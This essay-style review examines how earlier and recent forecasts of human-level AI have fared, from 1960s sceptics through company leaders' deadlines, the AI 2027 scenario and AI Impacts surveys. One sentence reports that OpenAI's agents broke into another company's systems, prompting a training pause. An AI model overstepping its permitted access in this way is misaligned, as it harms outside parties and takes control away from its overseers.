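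But Dreyfus also wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that in the long run intelligent machines would have to be something other than digital. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the day. He was right in that narrower sense, but his literal claim was wrong, since today's language models run on digital computers and routinely handle ambiguous sentences. He lost to a computer at chess much sooner, in 1967, when he played Mac Hack, a program from MIT.

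Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have. In 1997, just after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". A computer did so nineteen years later. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote in 2004 that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine finding rules to replace the driver. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary.

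These sceptics were right that translation by hand-written rules worked badly and that the Go programs of 1997 were weak. But they wrongly assumed that machines using other methods would have the same limits.

Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggesting in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later Shannon wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells "within the next decade or two", and he was right about that as well. He also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, but gave no date.

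### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. They classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range.

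Experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Among the experts, 21 predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-experts' predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

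Four years later, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts was unsound. The published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. Its label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and lay people who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

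Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The cluster is still there, but it is much weaker among the other AI researchers. The new window is also 50% wider than the old one, so more predictions would fall within it by chance.

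The research project AI Impacts cleaned the data further, removing duplicates, survey averages and entries that weren't about general AI. With a few additions, this left 65 predictions, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2031 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the rest. The futurists and "the rest" are only six people each. All four dates are still in the future, so it isn't yet possible to tell which group is most accurate.

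The similarity between failed predictions and the others is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only predictions of AI before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures can't include long-range forecasts from recent decades. The habit of predicting that AI is about twenty years away is stronger evidence, but only if it persists, because "twenty years" can't be right in both 1970 and 2000. Most of the predictions in the data were made within two decades of one another, however, so some of the clustering may be agreement.

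Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts doesn't depend on the faulty column. Experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and an AI forecaster may wait decades for any. People are also better at estimating how long steady work will take than at predicting when insights will come. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, although they knew exactly what they had to prove. If human-level AI needs new insights, forecasters don't even know what those are.

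### When the hype peaked

Muehlhauser read original texts and several histories of AI, and found one main wave of promises of human-level machines before 1990, from 1956 to about 1973. People often describe the field's history as one such promise after another. Some researchers of the time believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding thinking in general, which helps explain why a decade or two seemed enough to build such machines.

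Even then the famous optimists weren't typical. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human level. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group was right, because machines had not reached that level by 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the median answer as 50 years, the third most distant in eleven surveys. However, the 1972 questionnaire apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50.

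After 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a near prospect. AI Impacts' cleaned collection of predictions has only three individual forecasts of it from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. One of them configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn against inflated expectations. Investors lost money when the market for expert systems later collapsed, but the episode should not be counted as a second failed forecast of human-level AI.

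### What base rate the record supports

This record gives only a rough base rate, the share of similar claims that have come true. By 2012, fifteen dated predictions of human-level AI had failed and none had succeeded. If these were independent trials, a true success rate of 18% would still produce fifteen failures in a row about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The fifteen predictions weren't independent, though, because they were all wrong for the same reason: human-level AI didn't exist in 2012. Until an invention arrives, everyone who predicted an earlier date is wrong, as was true of the aeroplane the day before its first flight.

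The forecasters weren't independent either. Of the 65 predictions, Muehlhauser traced 5 to the first AI scientists, 18 to a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 to one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The futurists were on the same mailing lists or corresponded with people who were. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r, their mean forecast is only as reliable as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of 18 forecasts would be about as reliable as the mean of two independent ones.

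Comparing how long people expected to wait with how long they did wait avoids reducing everything to hits and misses:

| Prediction | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: computer fools 30% of questioners | 50 years | About 73 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 10 years | 40 years |
| Simon, 1960: any human work | 20 years | More than 66 years |
| Good, 1962: machines take over the hardest science | 16 years | More than 64 years |
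| Hut, 1997: computer beats humans at Go | 100 years | 19 years |
| Musk, 2020: AI vastly smarter than humans | 5 years | More than 6 years |

The chess forecast allowed a quarter of the time actually needed, and the Go forecast allowed five times too much. An error of up to fourfold in either direction would put the events predicted by the five-year claim anywhere from early 2028 to 2046. But most of these forecasts are famous because they were wrong, so they are not a representative sample.

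Keenable's list has the same problem to a greater degree, because it contains only misses. It records 44 missed deadlines from 30 people, and only two of them were too pessimistic. Keenable had earlier counted one miss per person and got 23, so the number of failures depends on the counting rule. A list of misses can't give a success rate, and it tends to leave out sceptics who were right. David Levy, a chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He is on the list because he lost later versions of the bet. Meanwhile, people keep quoting the 1957 lecture, which a reviewer for The New York Review of Books was already using against the promoters of reasoning machines in about 1983. The failures that people remember are also a small part of the record. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level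 AI made by 2018.

Selection also biases published forecasts. People who expect quick progress are more likely to go into AI, and surprising dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the bias from volunteered predictions makes the typical date less than a decade too early, and that the bias from especially optimistic groups makes it about two decades too early. These corrections are rough guesses, but they are more useful than a general rule that AI forecasts fail. They also apply to forecasts by people who run AI companies.

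The early failures may not belong in the same class as today's forecasts. In 1961, Minsky doubted that the IBM 704 could match people in fairly broad areas, though he didn't rule it out. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. If slow hardware made human-level AI impossible in those decades, we can learn little from their failures about a period with fast hardware.

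The choice of starting year matters a great deal, as a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. If something hasn't happened in n years, the rule gives it a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of happening in the next m. Counting from the first AI workshop in 1956, n is 70, and the chance of human-level AI in the next five years is 5/76, or about 7%. Counting from 2012, when neural networks trained on fast graphics chips began to win image-recognition contests, n is 14 and the chance is 25%. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the rule leaves out everything researchers have learned in the meantime.

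However, leaving out the early decades omits a relevant example. In 1957, Simon and Newell believed they already had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve difficult problems, and that any large, fast computer could show intuition and learning. They didn't realize that their hardware was an obstacle. Better hardware has since removed it, but forecasters in 2026 may face another obstacle that they can't see.

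## Predictions by AI company leaders and scenario writers since 2023

In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted what computers would do within ten years. The heads of today's AI companies often predict one or two years ahead, and sometimes only a few months, so several of their deadlines have already passed. This gives forecasters the quick feedback that their predecessors lacked, but only on individual steps towards the outcome in the five-year claim.

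### Deadlines that have passed

Amodei said in March 2025 that "in 3 to 6 months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", which made September 2025 the deadline. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. The writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, judged the prediction "False in the relevant sense", and readers disagreed about which sense was relevant. Lines of code are easy to count, but a simple script can produce millions that nobody needs. One reader preferred to count the code that big technology companies merge into their products, and expected AI's share of that to have been below 90%. Another pointed out that Amodei had been talking about jobs, so he probably meant economically useful code, but still thought he was probably wrong.

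Altman wrote in January 2025 that the year might bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as booking a trip. OpenAI released one for general use that July, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that such assistants struggled to find regular users. Coding agents did much better, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Agents had therefore joined the workforce in software development, but there is little sign that they changed the output of companies in general that year.

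Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning by the end of 2025. jessicata rated this prediction "Mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. During 2025, Musk predicted a digital superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything" for that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". The later deadline is the end of this month, December 2026. Musk no longer seems to expect AI to meet it, since he told The Economist in July 2026 that AI would need around five more years to beat people at everything.

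The leaders' clearest success is a prediction that OpenAI itself judged to have come true. In October 2025, according to The Information, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026. Altman gave the same deadline. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

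By mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) adds that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what researchers delegated. These limits are consistent with a definition that allows for human direction, but four to eight hours is well short of "a few days", and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. The prediction probably came true, though its target was loosely defined and no outsider has checked whether it was met.

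OpenAI has also been too cautious. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted anything like this, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

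### Deadlines still to come

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025: AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Almost certain to fail |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI replaces the work of all software developers | January 2027 | People still steer coding agents |
| Anthropic, 2025: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly met, mainly in mathematics |
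| Amodei, January 2026: Nobel-level research in several fields | January 2028 | Arguably met in one field |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI reports strong progress |
| Altman, 2025: AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Huang, 2024: AI passes any test that people take | March 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026: half of white-collar jobs disappear | January 2031 | No large effect on employment so far |

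Anthropic's prediction is the best defined of these. In October 2024, Amodei (2024) wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. The following year, Anthropic wrote with much less hedging, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It can direct laboratory equipment and complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

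AI now meets the requirement of proving unsolved theorems. It looks much further from working alone for weeks if half-day tasks at OpenAI usually needed a human to step in, but those figures end in July and companies have released stronger models since. One of jessicata's readers noticed that Anthropic had promised less than it seemed to, because a Nobel-winning discovery takes years and the company spoke only of tasks that a laureate could finish in hours, days or weeks.

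The three Davos predictions come from a paraphrase by Kahn, which matters most for the first because its wording is ambiguous. "Replace the work of all software developers" could mean that AI is able to do all of that work (capability) or that employers have handed it over to AI (deployment). January 2027 looks too early for either.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said at Stanford in March 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years if it means passing the tests that people take. He thought AGI by other definitions might take longer, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work. People who quote him as promising AGI by 2029 leave out his definition. A machine that passed every exam in 2029 would prove Huang right but leave both halves of the five-year claim open, because passing exams doesn't show that a machine can do a job.

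### One in five, or a few months late

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades forecasts by whether they came true by their deadlines. As of its last update on 4 September, the site had settled five of its eleven forecasts, and only one had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had bet correctly that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. All three settled forecasts by company leaders (Amodei's about code, Altman's about agents and Musk's about 2025) were wrong, as was Hinton's about radiologists.

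Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, looks instead at how late the predicted developments arrived. Reviewing 18 months of progress, he found that company leaders had been too optimistic, but "only a little". When they said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

Two people can judge the same record differently and both be right. Suppose four predictions each have a deadline of six months. Three come true after 8, 12 and 18 months, and the fourth has still not come true. Someone who counts met deadlines reports zero out of four, while someone who measures delay reports that the three events came less than seven months late on average. Counting deadlines treats a prediction that comes true late the same as one that never does. Measuring delay can easily leave out the fourth prediction, which has no final delay to average,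 although it may be the worst of the four.

Measuring a delay also requires knowing when the predicted event happened. Todd's rule implies that AI should have been writing 90% of the code by about September 2026, but without an agreed way to count code, nobody can show that this happened or say in which month.

The choice of predictions affects the result at least as much as the method. AI Forecast Ledger selects the "loudest" ones, and people who make loud predictions tend to promise a lot. It omits OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, which was too cautious. With one hit in only five cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The grading rules also matter. AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, although his forecast was about what software could do. Two AI models check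 the verdicts, but this can't correct for a question that measures the wrong thing.

The annual State of AI Report covers a broader list of predictions about the industry and has a better success rate. It has graded 69 of its predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report grades its own predictions, so these figures may be too high, but they suggest that AI forecasts with short deadlines come true more often than one time in five.

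Todd has a stake in his verdict. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for hype. If nearly everyone underestimated AI, the article looks better. He admits errors of his own, but in most of them he expected too little, which supports his case. The 18 months he covers also fall in a period when AI kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. For predictions about 2025 alone, jessicata found mostly overestimates, but warned that optimists are overrepresented among the people who make such predictions. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, so his verdict on the leaders is about what AI can do and covers little of what they claimed about the economy.

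It's unclear how his rule applies to longer forecasts. If "six months" means six to 18 months, that could imply a delay of up to a year for any forecast, or a delay of up to twice the original wait. For the five-year forecast Musk made in July 2026, the first reading gives 2031 or 2032, and the second gives anything from 2031 to 2041. Predictions with deadlines of a few months can't show which reading is right.

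### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company's AI takes over all its coding early in 2027, speeds up its research and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that millions of people read it. Its lead writer was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He and his co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, stressed that they were highly uncertain and said at the launch that they hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality".

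The scenario includes numerical predictions with dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025 by estimating a pace for each. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario. If a company takes twelve months to reach a level that the scenario has it reach in six, the pace is 0.5. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

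| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
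| Gap between the best Chinese and American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

The SWE-bench miss was large relative to the predicted gain. Models started from 72%, so the scenario's forecast implied a gain of 13 points in a few months, and the actual gain was 2.5. Forecasters in a 2025 survey also overestimated progress on this test, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the same survey's forecasts were almost exactly right for a set of very hard mathematics problems and 20 points too low for Cybench, a hacking test.

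Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the model the group built in April 2025, but 0.66 times when compared with the curve the group published, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on the published graph would reasonably use the second figure.

The research speed-up matters most, because the scenario depends on AI helping to build better AI. Actual progress on this measure is behind the scenario, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. They now estimate that AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had once thought it did when the scenario began. Strong revenue doesn't make up for this, because it shows that customers will pay for the models but is much weaker evidence of whether AI can speed up research.

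The scenario's descriptions have held up fairly well. It described personal assistants that could order a burrito but failed to catch on, and coding agents that began to change programming. The title of its chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", also fits. The group thinks the scenario's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which one survey suggests has not grown as the scenario predicted. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead suggested that they might have picked a poor measure, a reader objected in the online discussion of their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The reader argued that people who work on AI meet others who care about it, so their impression that the public has noticed is less reliable than the survey. The group accepted that outsiders should trust the chosen measure over the group's impressions. They also argued that public awareness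 does not affect how fast AI improves, so it should perhaps not count towards the pace.

By July 2026 the group had raised its estimate from 65% to about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Part of the increase may come from the method. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction that had missed. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that was a worse indicator. AI has probably progressed faster in 2026, but the change from 65% to 75% is an imperfect measure of that.

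In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of that speed, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their whole window falls before the December 2031 deadline. But the calculation assumes that reality will follow the scenario's path at a lower speed, and the period of fastest progress in the scenario hasn't begun.

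### How the scenario's authors moved their dates

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that AI Futures Project had postponed the forecast it made in *AI 2027*. Several of them exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The mode is the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, which was 2027 when the scenario was published. The median is the date by which the forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the mode, although AGI will probably not arrive that year.

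However, the medians moved. The two define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the part of the five-year claim about thinking.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
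| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The delay in 2025 came partly from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These changes came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to handle coding tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

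These two forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier at different times, as people who learn from evidence should. But swings of two years or more within months also show how weakly the evidence constrains the dates.

The August update was AI Futures Project's latest as of late November, and it moved the dates slightly earlier again. According to a reader's comment on the group's blog, Kokotajlo's new median for AGI is November 2028, his most likely year is 2028, and he gives a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he will get a good Brier score of about 0.05 on that question. Lifland's April median is after December 2031, so the co-authors disagree about whether AI will probably match top experts by that date. When a reader pointed out that their views weren't converging, Lifland called this "somewhat concerning".

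The update's preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that they now work 2 times as fast as they would without AI, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when the speed-up reaches about 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in spring 2028. The estimate of the current speed-up is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own at 4 times, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a study he considers biased downward, would push it back to spring 2030.

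Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Other specialists are more doubtful. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, while a researcher in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance a little below 30%, up from about 15%.

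Since August, the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI had already paused some training of its newest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into another company's systems. If such pauses become common and AGI arrives later than forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland can say that the condition wasn't met. Anyone scoring the forecasts will then have to estimate how much of the delay the pauses caused.

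## Surveys of AI researchers

Company leaders and scenario writers volunteer their forecasts, which tends to make the published dates too early. Surveys reduce this bias because the organisers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts runs the longest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the team offered respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. About 15% replied, compared with 4% in a similar survey. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a fully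 representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

### How thousands of guesses become one date

AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of respondents, so that it can ask more questions and compare wordings. Some respondents give the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others give the chance that it will happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each respondent supplies three points on a curve showing how the event's probability rises over time.

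The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes. The curves are gamma distributions, which statisticians often use for waiting times. The team averages everyone's curves year by year into a single curve, and people quote the year it reaches 50% as the experts' median. That year isn't the middle respondent's date. If three researchers give HLMI chances of 95%, 35% and 20% by 2047, the average is 50%, even though two of the three think it unlikely by then.

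Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date this method gave for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts had also widened its recruitment from two conferences to six venues, so the two groups weren't quite comparable.

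Comparisons further back are harder. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median of 2040 to 2050, but their survey was older and used an easier definition of HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* polled 296 researchers about machines that could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. The differences between all these dates therefore partly reflect changes in the question.

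AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' forecasts had moved earlier again. The page also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 survey had about 1,200 more respondents. The answers are now two years old and were collected only a few months after companies released the first reasoning models, so even the newest survey in the series is a poor guide to what researchers think today.

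For the five-year claim, the chance by 2031 matters more than the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 18% by the end of 2031. The paper reports a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, so the chance by 2031 is below 10%. In 2023, researchers as a group thought the claim about ability was unlikely to come true in time, but far from absurd.

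### Sixty-nine years between two questions

The gap between the forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) is hard to justify, since occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, and the groups were large, so the gap did not arise because more cautious researchers were asked about occupations.

*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the question about full automation, respondents had to forecast when machines could take over several specific occupations. Either difference could lead to later dates for full automation. Someone who has just thought about a particular job may remember difficult parts of it that they wouldn't think of when asked about "every task". The first difference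 could explain most of the gap only if researchers expected a very serious disruption to science, so the second seems the more likely explanation.

Asking for a probability instead of a year can change researchers' forecasts of the same event. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, quotes an example from AI Impacts. Researchers asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Consistent answers to the second question would have been about 50%. But across ten narrower questions that Levermore checked, asking for a probability made the forecast later in five, earlier in two and no different in three. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, about as large as the shift in the HLMI date between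 the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

These inconsistencies suggest that most respondents had no settled date and came up with one when asked. The change between surveys is still informative because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical. But the dates themselves depend on survey design choices unrelated to AI, such as how the questions are worded.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows how much the forecast depends on the analysis. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight and looked at the median expert instead of the average curve. That expert gave human-level machines a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A journalist could therefore report from the same survey either that experts give such machines a 50% chance by 2047 or that the typical expert gives them 20% by 2048. The middle half of the experts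 ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048, which is too wide a spread to support saying that "experts expect" AI to match people by any particular year.

### Scoring 32 milestones

None of the dates forecast for HLMI has arrived yet, but the 2016 survey also contained forecasts of narrower achievements. Levermore scored 32 of these in February 2023. This is the only systematic scoring of these surveys, though Epoch AI has scored forecasts for 2025 from a different survey. Researchers had estimated how many years it would be until each achievement was "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. To allow for that extra year, Levermore scored what they had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

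| Milestone | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 3 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Write good Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |
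| Prove and generate top theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

Levermore judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been reached, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. The Brier score for their forecasts was 0.19 in the original version and 0.21 in Levermore's revised one. It would have been about 0.27 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had been "in general pretty accurate".

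That verdict is generous, because someone who knew nothing about AI and gave every milestone a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, almost exactly the same as the experts. The experts did know something about the order in which the milestones would arrive. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones once, the score worsened to 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts' advantage was real but smaller than that one shuffle made it look.

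The scoring method also put the researchers at a disadvantage, because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability they had stated. The Python forecast, with 10% at three years and 50% at ten, counted as only 10%. Six of the ten successes received 10% in this way. The verdicts were also partly subjective, and Levermore thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Reversing the verdict on one milestone scored at 10% changes the average by 0.025, more than the revision from 0.19 to 0.21.

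A total can also look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics. For example, the researchers had expected machines to fold laundry well years before they could write good Python.

### Unsolved mathematics

The largest forecasting error so far concerns mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved one. The December 2024 survey asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

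OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the survey. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move, always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. The Riemann hypothesis was solved on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with the company's internal Claude models. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict.

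The researchers had expected a solution to take about 30 years, and it took less than two. Their median of 2054 still left some chance of an early solution, about 4% by September 2026 if the chance is the same every year. A well-calibrated group that answers thirty or forty such questions should expect one or two surprises of that size, so a single miss proves little. But other forecasts about mathematics were also too late. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 10% chance of proving top theorems by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. That milestone also required AI to come up with theorems worth proving, so it may not be fully met even now.

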